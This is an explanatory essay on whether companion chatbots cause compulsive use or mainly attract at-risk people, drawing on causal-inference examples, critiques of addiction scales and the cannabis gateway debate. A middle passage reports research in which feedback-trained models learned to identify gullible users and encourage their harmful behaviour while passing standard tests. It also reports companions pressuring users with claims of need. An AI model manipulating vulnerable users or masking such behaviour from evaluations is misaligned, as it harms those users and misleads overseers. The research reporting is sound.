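# Do companion chatbots cause compulsive use, or attract people already at risk of it?

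## The two explanations and why they are hard to tell apart

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products are built for this, such as Replika and Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts when someone uses it this way, and many people seem to start doing so without intending to. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

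In many studies, heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier and have lower well-being than other people. Researchers also worry about compulsive use, which a person has trouble controlling and continues despite harm. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress without it. A person can have either problem without the other.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time on it ended the study lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and on a scale that measures something close to compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues,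 2026), which covered 119 articles, also reports an association between problematic use and mental health symptoms. But in the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, while use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. On one of their three measures of companionship, the gap was wider among intensive users.

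### Engagement tuning

People suspect the product partly because some companies use engagement tuning, which means training or designing a chatbot so that people talk to it longer or return more often. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, gave an unusually frank account of how it does this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company started with a small language model that it had trained further on novels. Instead of paying people to rate replies, it inferred ratings from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. The company then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict that label from the conversation so far. The live chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

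The company tested this by randomly assigning users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. The reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back on later days, by more than 30%. So design changes how much people use a chatbot. The test doesn't show whether it changes compulsive use, since users may have talked longer simply because the conversations were better.

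Pressure from companion chatbots may help keep people using them. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described messages in which companions claimed to need them, made affection conditional on their investment and repeatedly pressed for more contact. Such interviews cannot establish whether tuning for engagement produced these messages.

### Four accounts of the link

One explanation is that the chatbot causes the harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that time and attention that go to the chatbot no longer go to other people, and that well-being falls as a result.

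The other explanation is selection, where people at higher risk are more likely to start using the product or keep using it. The Character.AI survey has some evidence for this too, because people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for chatting. If selection were the whole explanation, users would have been just as unwell without the app.

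Both explanations could be true at once. A lonely person might turn to a chatbot, become lonelier from using it, and then use it more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults that found some evidence in each direction. However, the evidence for each direction came from a different measure of social connection, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory.

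The last account is a differential effect, meaning one that is larger in some people than in others. The chatbot would mainly harm vulnerable users, those who already had a higher risk of compulsive use before they started using it, for example because of loneliness, depression or few social ties. *Beyond Her* (2026) reports that nearly 44% of vulnerable users of role-play companions had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after use. This figure would be more informative with a comparison figure for similar people who didn't use companions. Chatbots could also help vulnerable users more than others. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with better well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. It also cites other work that links intensive companion use and weak human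 support to worse well-being.

Drug researchers have argued for decades over the same problem with cannabis and harder drugs, under the names "gateway hypothesis" and "common liability".

### What it means for a chatbot to cause something

A person's outcome might be coded as 1 if she uses any technology compulsively and 0 if she does not. Her counterfactual outcomes are Y(1), her outcome if she takes up a companion chatbot, and Y(0), her outcome if she does not. The chatbot has a causal effect on her if Y(1) and Y(0) differ. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person.

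Researchers therefore settle for an average over many people, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) shows how an average can hide effects on individuals, using an invented family of 20 who may or may not receive heart transplants. The transplant kills six of them, saves six and makes no difference to the other eight, so its average effect is zero. A chatbot that comforts some people and draws as many others into compulsive use would look harmless in the same way.

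The definition also requires that there be only one version of "using a chatbot". The textbook's example is a patient who would survive one surgeon's transplant and die under another's, so a transplant has no single effect on him. Companion chatbots differ at least as much as surgeons do. The definition also requires that one person's outcome not depend on whether other people use the product, which is doubtful here. Someone who turns from friends to a chatbot also leaves those friends with less company, as noted in the follow-up study of Character.AI users.

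### A thousand people and a harmless chatbot

Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 are vulnerable to compulsive use of technology. Half of them use a companion chatbot, and so do a tenth of the other 800. That makes 100 + 80 = 180 users and 820 non-users. Suppose also that 30% of the vulnerable people and 5% of the rest use some technology compulsively, whether or not they use a chatbot, so the chatbot has no effect on compulsive use in this example.

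Among the users there are 30 + 4 = 34 compulsive people, or 18.9%. Among the non-users there are 30 + 36 = 66, or 8.0%. Users are 2.35 times as likely to be compulsive, although the chatbot has harmed no one. The whole gap comes from vulnerability, which is a confounder, something that affects both chatbot use and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them.

The same totals could also arise if the 180 users were a random draw from the thousand. Without the chatbot, 8.0% of them, or 14 or 15 people, would then have been compulsive, the same rate as everybody else. If 34 of them are compulsive, the chatbot would have caused the other 19 or 20 cases.

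A combination of the two explanations would produce the same counts. Suppose vulnerable people are drawn to the chatbot as before, but their underlying risk of compulsive use is 12%, compared with 7.5% for everyone else. Suppose also that the chatbot raises the risk to 28% for vulnerable users and doesn't change it for other users.

| | Selection only | Effect only | Selection, plus an effect on the vulnerable |
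|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people among the 180 users | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Users who would be compulsive without the chatbot | 34 | 14 or 15 | 18 |
| Users who are compulsive with it | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Cases the chatbot caused | 0 | 19 or 20 | 16 |
| Compulsive people among the 820 non-users | 66 | 66 | 66 |

A survey that recorded only who uses a chatbot and who is compulsive could not tell these three worlds apart, and surveying a million people instead of a thousand would not help. The observed gap is always a sum of two parts:

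E[Y | user] − E[Y | non-user] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | user] + (E[Y(0) | user] − E[Y(0) | non-user])

The left side is the gap measured in the survey, 10.8 percentage points. The first term on the right is the chatbot's effect on the people who use it, and the bracketed term is the gap that would have existed anyway. The effect and the bracketed term are 0 and 10.8 points in the selection-only world, 10.8 and 0 in the effect-only world, and about 8.9 and 1.9 in the mixed world.

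Comparing users with equally vulnerable non-users would separate the two explanations if vulnerability could be measured perfectly. In the selection-only world, 30% of both vulnerable users and vulnerable non-users are compulsive, while in the mixed world the figures are 28% and 12%. But suppose a questionnaire identifies only half of the vulnerable people. Among those it does not flag in the selection-only world, 19 of 130 users are compulsive (14.6%), against 51 of 770 non-users (6.6%). The ratio is still 2.2, so most of the false association remains after the correction. If people fill in the questionnaire after months of using the chatbot, the chatbot may already have made them lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness would then hide some of the harm.

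### An outcome that only users can have

The example avoided a problem by counting compulsive use of *any* technology. People worry about compulsive use of the chatbot itself, and the rate of that among non-users is zero by definition. Any comparison of users with non-users will therefore show a higher rate among users, simply because compulsive use requires use. Cannabis researchers don't have this problem when they study heroin use, because someone who has never used cannabis can still take heroin.

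Emotional dependence on a chatbot has the same defect, because only users can develop it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, therefore runs two separate analyses. It compares users with non-users on loneliness, which both groups can have, and looks at dependence only among users. This approach is sound, but people who become dependent may differ from other users in the same ways that users differ from non-users, so the selection problem also arises among users.

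Researchers can fix the comparison in three ways, each of which gives a question that data could answer. They can choose an outcome that non-users can also have, give the comparison group a different chatbot instead of none, or widen the outcome to compulsive use of anything.

**Does chatbot use change outcomes that non-users also have, such as loneliness?** If use makes people lonelier, then using chatbots less would help them. Time limits and designs that let a conversation end would be worth having, and support could start with cutting down. An age limit would protect young people who would otherwise have started, provided the effect holds at their age, which studies of adults cannot show. If use does not change loneliness, taking the chatbot away will not reduce it and may remove a comfort. Help would then do more good if it addressed the person's isolation.

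**Does one design produce more compulsive use than another?** Everyone in this comparison has a chatbot, so compulsive chatbot use can again serve as the outcome, and the comparison specifies which chatbots are being tested. A clear difference would let companies and regulators change one feature without restricting the whole product. It would also let struggling users switch to a plainer version instead of quitting. Age rules could also target specific designs. According to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), Character.AI's restrictions for under-18s include a cap of two hours a day and a ban on open-ended chats. The cap limits the amount of use, while the ban removes one kind of product, and only the ban depends on designs differing in their effects. If designs turned out not to differ, redesign wouldn't reduce compulsive use, and efforts to reduce it would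 have to rely on limiting access and helping users.

**Would the same people have become compulsive users of something else?** The chatbot may take the place of a game, a social media feed or a betting app. If it does, an age limit would mostly move vulnerable teenagers to another product, and the case for the limit depends on whether that product is any better for them. Support would have to address the person's trouble with control across products, and a safer chatbot would reduce total compulsive use only if people stayed with it. If the chatbot instead creates cases that would not otherwise exist, both redesign and age limits look far more worthwhile. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved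 more habit-forming. A habit is far from compulsion, but the result hints that it matters what people would do without a chatbot, since the alternative can also be habit-forming.

### Why selection would not clear the product

Even if a company's heaviest users were already unwell when they started using its chatbot, the chatbot could still have caused their compulsive use. In the table's mixed world, vulnerable people are heavily over-represented among users, and the chatbot also caused 16 of the 34 cases, all 16 among vulnerable people.

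Selection also depends partly on the product, because it covers who stays as well as who starts, and engagement tuning is designed to change who stays. Irvine and colleagues entered each Chai conversation into their dataset once for every chatbot reply, so the people who talked longest supplied the most examples. If those people are disproportionately vulnerable, the reward model learns largely from them what keeps a person talking.

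*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users had a background that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded replies that encouraged harmful behaviour such as substance abuse. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Because the users were simulated and the reward was approval rather than time spent, the experiment shows that a model can learn to behave this way, but not how often companion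 apps do. Average effects can hide this kind of harm. If a chatbot raised the rate of harm by 50 percentage points in 2% of its users and didn't affect the others, the average over all users would rise by only one percentage point.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that what a company intended matters less than whether it could foresee the harm and acted to reduce it. On that view, evidence that a chatbot attracts vulnerable people makes the company's position worse in one respect, because the company can no longer say that harm to them was unforeseeable. But the argument applies only if the chatbot causes harm. If the same people would have fared just as badly with any other pastime, the company may owe them help, but it has not made them worse off.

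## What counts as compulsive chatbot use and how it is measured

Unlike in the worked example, researchers can't simply count compulsive use. They have to infer it from questionnaires or usage records, many of which measure something else. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 papers on conversational AI and found that labels such as reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that some researchers treat "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while others insist that dependence is much milder.

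The quoted items below all come from one questionnaire that Dagnino and colleagues criticise for combining them in a single score.

| | What it means | What a researcher might ask or record |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How long or how often a person chats | Minutes per day in the app's records |
| Habit | Use that a cue sets off automatically | Whether the person opens the app at bedtime without deciding to |
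| Attachment | A felt bond with a particular chatbot | "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress without it | "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" |
| Reliance for tasks | Handing over work or thinking | Whether the person can still do the task alone |
| Compulsive use | Trouble controlling use, which continues despite harm | "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" |

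The amount of time someone spends with a chatbot doesn't show whether their use is compulsive. A housebound man might talk to a companion for four hours a day, enjoy it, sleep well and keep up with his family. A student might use one for 40 minutes a day, always when she should be working, and fail a course after trying three times to delete the app. Only the student's use is compulsive, but a study that measured only time would rank the man as the worse case. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, likewise notes that people who use chatbots with similar frequency may be casually enjoying them or relying on them to manage distress.

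### The nearest official diagnosis

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists a disorder of chatbot use. The closest model is gaming disorder in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which has three core criteria:

- The person has impaired control over gaming, for example over when to start, how long to play or when to stop.
- Gaming takes increasing priority over other interests and daily activities.
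- The person continues or plays more despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, work, education or another important area. It must normally last at least 12 months, although a clinician can diagnose a severe case sooner. If "chatting" replaces "gaming", the first and third criteria together amount to compulsive use. The criteria do not include a number of hours, loneliness or fondness for the game.

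The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study. It proposes nine criteria, of which a person must meet five within a year. These include withdrawal symptoms, a need for more and more playing time, and gaming to escape or relieve a bad mood, none of which ICD-11 requires. Most chatbot scales borrow from the DSM-5-TR list or from similar lists for other addictions, and the mood criterion causes problems.

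ICD-11 also has a residual category for other addictive behaviours. A clinician could use it for a patient who cannot stop using a chatbot, but it has no criteria specific to chatbots.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue against calling heavy chatbot use an addiction until there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control and psychological distress. They counted at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They worry that such scales treat an ordinary behaviour as a disease, as earlier panics about new technology did.

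Addiction questionnaires can classify ordinary social behavior as addiction. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2021) adapted a social media addiction scale to ask about spending time with friends in person. By the usual scoring rules, 69% of participants were addicted to their friends. The same problem may affect a survey that Diel and colleagues describe, in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. Such percentages depend on where researchers set the cutoff, and they mean little until someone shows that people above it are worse off than people below it.

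A 2026 critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), the reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They accepted that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but concluded that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

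Other researchers see a clinical problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to a chatbot or feared they might be. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with other parts of life and relapse after quitting. They found three patterns: role-play in fantasy worlds, attachment to a chatbot as friend or partner, and endless question-and-answer loops. Shen said in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that the paper was the first to make a strong case for AI addiction. In response to critics, her team argues that a problem can harm people before any diagnostic manual names it.

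*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a potential behavioural addiction that may interact with a risk of psychosis in vulnerable people. It is a viewpoint article that draws on emerging clinical observations, so it mainly offers a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The Reddit posts are good evidence that some people try to stop using chatbots and cannot. Because the researchers selected posts by people who already suspected they were addicted, the posts can't show how common this is or whether it is a separate disorder. The critics are therefore right about the diagnosis, but chatbots could cause people to lose control of their use whether or not this is a separate disorder.

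### Wanting without liking

Some researchers look for a sign of dependence that would appear before any serious harm. They base this sign on incentive-sensitisation theory, which the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 to explain why people keep taking drugs they no longer enjoy. The theory distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure a thing gives, from *wanting*, the urge for it when something brings it to mind.

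Wanting and pleasure depend on partly different brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, stop seeking food, but they still make the facial movements that go with pleasure when an experimenter puts something sweet in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge argued that repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to cues, such as the sight of a syringe, while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

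If people return to a chatbot because they enjoy the conversations, their wish to return should fall as their enjoyment does. If they enjoy the conversations less but want to return as much as before or more, something other than pleasure is bringing them back, possibly the start of dependence. Researchers have tracked both enjoyment and the wish to return over four weeks in a trial that varied how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship.

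A gap between how much people use a chatbot and how much they enjoy it is weaker evidence of compulsion than it seems, because enjoyment of most new things fades and people have ordinary reasons to continue, such as comfort on a bad day. They may also feel guilty about leaving a companion that claims to need them, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* attributes to their urge to care for others.

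The questionnaires also don't match the theory. In the theory, wanting is an urge that can conflict with what a person consciously wants. Someone who sincerely intends to quit but opens the app at every notification is a clear example, yet she would score low on a question about whether she intends to seek out AI companionship in future.

### The main scales

The four-week ChatGPT trial used four questionnaires that recur in this field. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists their sources.

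The researchers measured compulsive use with the problematic chatbot use scale (PCUS). It began as a scale for ChatGPT, and Dagnino and colleagues say its developers based it on the DSM-5-TR criteria for internet gaming disorder. A typical item on this kind of scale would concern failed attempts to cut down, or thinking about the chatbot while doing other things.

The researchers measured emotional dependence with the nine-item affective dependence scale (ADS-9), which psychologists wrote to measure dependence on another person. It covers needing someone and suffering in their absence, and the trial substituted the chatbot for the person. On both scales, each participant's score was the average of their answers, from 1 to 5. A higher group average therefore means that people agreed more strongly with the items, but it doesn't show how many of them, if any, had lost control of their use.

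The other two questionnaires measure social life, so people who don't use chatbots can answer them too. Most loneliness scales are based on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how often, from never to often, statements such as "I lack companionship" apply. The trial used the Lubben scale to measure socialising, which counts the relatives and friends a person sees or can call on. A person with a large family can still feel lonely, so results may depend on which measure a study uses, as they did in Folk and Dunn's 12-month study of turning to AI for companionship.

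Researchers measure separation distress in more varied ways. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study that asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion or other things, including a pet. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it, and this contrast suggests a sense of personal loss. The paper treats separation distress as one of four signs of true attachment. The others are keeping the companion close, turning to it for comfort, and gaining the confidence to do other things from it.

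Does such distress count as a withdrawal symptom? *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief and anger of Replika users who lost the app's erotic role-play as resembling withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly removes a service that people relied on for support. Grief alone is not evidence of addiction, since people also grieve for dogs. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests a more useful test, which is whether difficulty adapting to the loss predicts lasting distress or disruption better than the strength of the bond does. It presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

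### Scales that measure the wrong thing

Diel and colleagues found that some researchers studying AI dependence adapted scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, while others wrote their own. Several of the new scales list symptoms of addiction in a way that may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on the chatbot to get things done. A programmer who would struggle to work without ChatGPT could get the same score as someone who cannot bear an evening without a companion chatbot. Other scales measure how attached people feel, but not dependence.

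Dagnino and colleagues checked how often questionnaire items matched what researchers said they were studying. Of the 15 studies of addiction or compulsive use where they could make this comparison, seven used items that mainly measured addiction or compulsive use. Two measured reliance for thinking tasks, one measured emotional dependence, and the other five used a mixture or items that the reviewers could not classify. Four of the six studies framed around emotional dependence used items on addictive behaviour. One questionnaire in the collection included seven items from a scale of fast food addiction.

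A scale that mixes loss of control with emotional reliance can predetermine whether a study finds that chatbots attract people already at risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a scale of six items, each rated from 1 to 7. Three concern control: difficulty cutting down, distress without access, and continued use despite harm. The other three concern feeling understood by the AI, relying on it for emotional stability, and putting it ahead of communication with people. The paper states that the scale is non-clinical and has no threshold for a disorder.

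Suppose lonely users and other users have the same trouble controlling their use, and both groups average 2 on the first three items. Lonely users have fewer people to turn to, so suppose they average 5 on the last three items, while other users average 3. The average across all six items is then 3.5 for lonely users and 2.5 for the others. A researcher who treats this average as a measure of compulsive use will conclude that lonely users are more prone to it, when they only seek more comfort from the chatbot.

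The same flaw can also make the product seem to have an effect when it has none. If people become lonelier during a study for any reason, their scores may rise even though their control over their use hasn't changed. If only the vulnerable users become lonelier, the product will seem to affect them more than other users.

Measures of dependence sometimes explicitly include insecurity. Dagnino and colleagues describe a scale of dependence on AI whose five components include a feeling of vulnerability, a search for external validation and a fear of becoming obsolete. Five other studies in their review used this scale. Any of them that found more dependence among insecure people would have found it partly because the scale counts insecurity as dependence.

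Chatting to escape a bad mood may be how compulsive use begins, so it is better to score the items about mood separately than to delete them all. Researchers could then test whether people who chat for comfort later lose control of their chatbot use, which they cannot do with a single combined score.

### What usage records can and cannot correct

People are also poor judges of how much they use technology. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of only about 0.38 between what people reported and what devices recorded, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For scales of problematic use, the correlation with recorded use was about 0.25. Some of the mismatch between these scales and recorded use is reasonable, since heavy use and compulsive use are different things.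 But if unhappy people overestimate their use more than happy people do, surveys will show a link between use and unhappiness that device records would not.

People may also misdescribe what they use a chatbot for. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues on Character.AI, in which 92.9% of users showed companionship behaviour in their chat records but only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. Some of the difference arises because the question asked only for the main reason, and a person who came for entertainment can still confide in a character now and then.

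Phang and colleagues tried to measure emotional use from users' conversations. They used a language model to run 25 automatic classifiers, each designed to detect one sign, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. One was for signs of "potentially compulsive or unhealthy interaction patterns". This method doesn't rely on users' memories, and no human has to read private chats. But a classifier may miss users who are struggling to stop if they never mention it.

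Longer conversations also give the classifiers more chances to make a mistake. In the trial data, a conversation counted as showing a sign if any single message did. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages at random, it would flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users who have long conversations would then look more troubled even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues ran a further analysis to adjust for this bias.

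Usage records would be most informative when combined with users' own intentions. If users set themselves a limit and the app records how often they break it, researchers can observe failures of control without relying on users' memory or mood. They would still have to ask users about harm, because the records only cover what happens in the app.

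## How drug researchers tested the gateway hypothesis against common liability

Even a perfect measure of compulsive use would not show what causes it. Drug researchers had a simpler outcome to record, whether someone has tried cocaine, yet they have argued for about fifty years over whether cannabis use leads people to try it. The gateway hypothesis is that using one drug itself raises the chance of later using another. The rival view, common liability, is that one underlying disposition explains the use of both.

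### Kandel's sequence

The sociologist Denise Kandel started the debate in the 1970s. She and Richard Faust surveyed 5,468 secondary school students in New York State twice, six months apart (Lynskey and Agrawal, 2018, *Denise Kandel's classic work on the gateway sequence of drug acquisition*). The students typically began with beer or wine, moved on to tobacco or spirits, then to cannabis, and finally to other illegal drugs. Nearly everyone who had used a drug at one stage had already used drugs from the earlier stages.

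Many students stopped partway through the sequence, and most cannabis users still do. *Is Cannabis a Gateway Drug?* (Nöel and Wang, 2018), a review for the US Department of Justice, cites survey figures in which 32% of Americans who had ever used cannabis had also used cocaine, and 4% had used heroin. Kandel and Faust warned that their findings did not show that anything in the drugs themselves pushes people from one to the next. In later work with Kazuo Yamaguchi, Kandel made a more causal claim, that preventing early cannabis use would reduce the use of other illegal drugs. If common liability is the whole explanation, though, keeping a teenager away from cannabis does not change how likely they are to try cocaine later.

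Supporters of the gateway hypothesis relied on three facts, which the American research institute RAND lists in *Using Marijuana May Not Raise the Risk of Using Harder Drugs* (2003):

- **Order.** Almost everyone who has used both cannabis and hard drugs used cannabis first.
- **Relative risk.** Cannabis users are many times more likely than non-users to go on to hard drugs.
- **Dose-response.** The more often people use cannabis, the more likely they are to use hard drugs later.

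Fergusson and Horwood followed a group of young people in New Zealand from birth. *Does cannabis use encourage other forms of illicit drug use?* reports that 26% of the group had used other illegal drugs by age 21, and that all but three of those users had tried cannabis first. People who used cannabis more than 50 times a year took up other illegal drugs at 140 times the rate of non-users. After the researchers adjusted for childhood, family and adolescent lifestyle, the rate was still 59 times as high. A few unmeasured differences between people seem unlikely to explain a ratio that large.

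### A simulation with no gateway in it

In 2002 Andrew Morral, Daniel McCaffrey and Susan Paddock of RAND asked whether the three facts could arise if cannabis had no effect at all. They used answers from more than 58,000 Americans aged 12 to 25, who had taken part in national household surveys between 1982 and 1994. These surveys had asked people when they first had the opportunity to use each drug. The researchers then built a statistical model with three ingredients:

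1. Each young person has a propensity to use drugs. It follows a bell curve, so most people are near the middle, and the same propensity applies to cannabis and to hard drugs.
2. Each person gets a first opportunity to use each drug at some age, and the opportunity to use cannabis usually comes earlier.
3. After that, only propensity and chance decide whether the person takes the drug. Having used cannabis makes no difference to whether someone tries hard drugs.

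The model reproduced all three facts. In the surveys, 1.6% of adolescents had tried hard drugs before cannabis, and the model predicted 1.1%. It closely matched the relationship between how often people used cannabis and whether they started using hard drugs. It predicted a bigger difference in risk between cannabis users and non-users than the surveys showed.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers have a high propensity to use drugs and the other 8,000 have a low one. All of them can get cannabis at 15 and cocaine at 18. In the high-propensity group, 90% try cannabis and 50% try cocaine. In the low-propensity group, 25% try cannabis and 1% try cocaine. Within each group, cannabis users are no more likely than non-users to try cocaine. Suppose 1,200 of the high-propensity cannabis users smoke weekly, but only 200 of the low-propensity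 users do.

| Cannabis use | Teenagers | Later try cocaine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,200 | 160 | 2.6% |
| Occasional | 2,400 | 318 | 13% |
| Weekly | 1,400 | 602 | 43% |

Cannabis users are about nine times as likely as non-users to try cocaine, and weekly users are the most likely. Of the 1,080 teenagers who try cocaine, 920 also used cannabis, all of them before cocaine because they could get it three years earlier. Yet taking cannabis away from all of them would not prevent any of the cocaine use.

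Critics replied that showing that an alternative is feasible does not refute the gateway hypothesis. RAND accepts this in its summary, and Lynskey and Agrawal make the same point. A model in which propensity varied a little less and cannabis had some effect might fit the surveys just as well. But the simulation did weaken the original argument, because if both explanations predict the three facts, observing them gives no reason to prefer either. Even a very large relative risk doesn't help much, because a wide enough spread in propensity can produce one.

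### Common liability and the boys who reversed the order

Michael Vanyukov, Ralph Tarter and their colleagues developed common liability into a fuller theory. They argue that people vary along a single scale in their risk of using and becoming addicted to drugs in general, and that which drug someone takes first depends largely on what is available. *Lower Strength Alcohol Products*, a review for European alcohol policy, summarizes the support for the theory as genetic data pointing to common sources of variation in the use of different drugs, an identifiable basis in the brain and a plausible evolutionary explanation. Shared genes are good evidence that a common disposition exists, but they don't rule out that using a drug adds to the risk.

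If the common liability theory is right, it should not matter much which drug comes first. Tarter and colleagues tested this in *Predictors of Marijuana Use in Adolescents Before and After Licit Drug Use* (2006). They recruited 224 boys at age 10 to 12 and planned to follow them until 22. The fathers of 95 boys had a disorder involving an illegal drug, so the sample included many boys at high risk. The researchers counted a drug only if a boy had taken it in the past month and ranked it among his three favourites. By this standard, 99 boys used only alcohol or tobacco, 97 started with those and moved on to cannabis, and 28 started with cannabis and later took up alcohol or tobacco.

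The boys who started with cannabis differed from those who followed the usual order on only three of 35 measures of personality, family, friends, school and neighbourhood. Their neighbourhoods were in poorer physical condition, they had more exposure to drugs there, and their parents were more neglectful. Of the boys who followed the usual order, 43% later developed a cannabis use disorder, compared with 50% of those who reversed it. For alcohol use disorder, the figures were 53% and 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

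With only 28 boys in the reverse group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and a gap of 16 percentage points for alcohol is not small. Every boy in the comparison had also used both cannabis and a legal drug. If alcohol makes people more likely to use cannabis and cannabis makes them more likely to drink, both orders could lead to the same result. The study is therefore better evidence against a fixed sequence of drugs than against the idea that using one drug leads to using another.

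Research in other countries also counts against a fixed order of drug use. Lynskey and Agrawal cite a comparison of 17 countries in which people in Japan and Nigeria, where cannabis is rare, took up other illegal drugs without using cannabis first. They conclude that access and availability affect both the order in which people start using drugs and their risk of moving on to others. The dispute about causes has continued, and in *Response to Vanyukov* (2021), Reed, Wootton and Munafò defended causality as a valid question to ask about the gateway hypothesis.

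### Nicotine and cocaine in mice

Animal experiments avoid the problem of selection because the researcher decides which animals get the drug. Denise Kandel took part in the best-known of these experiments, described in *Molecular mechanism for a gateway drug* (Levine et al., 2011). Mice drank water containing nicotine for seven days, then received nicotine and cocaine together for four, according to Psychiatric News' *Evidence Backs Gateway Hypothesis in Drug Addiction*.

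Levine and colleagues measured how much more active the mice became after repeated doses of cocaine, and how strongly the mice came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. Nicotine increased the activity response by 98% and the chamber preference by 78%. The researchers also found changes in a part of the brain that is important for addiction. So nicotine can cause an animal to respond differently to another drug.

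The implications of these animal experiments for teenagers are much less clear. Lynskey and Agrawal point out that a mouse does not decide to try cocaine, so such experiments don't address choice, which is central to the gateway hypothesis. Many studies of people also count those who used a drug only once, a far lower exposure than the animals received. In her later work, Kandel defined a gateway drug as one that "lowers the threshold for addiction to other agents". This definition changes the question from whether someone starts using a second drug to how easily they become addicted to it.

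Data on people fit the new definition, but they still can't separate a gateway effect from common liability. *Nicotine Gateway Effects on Adolescent Substance Use* cites a US survey in which 20.2% of cocaine users who had smoked before trying cocaine became dependent on cocaine, compared with 6.3% of those who tried cocaine before smoking. These people weren't randomly assigned to try one drug first, so those who smoked first may have differed in other ways that affected their risk of dependence.

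Lynskey and Agrawal think that if cannabis leads to other drugs, the reasons are more likely to be social. Someone who buys cannabis may meet people who sell or use cocaine, and a pleasant first experience may make other drugs seem less frightening. This would still be a causal effect, but it would depend on how people get cannabis, so a change in the law could alter it.

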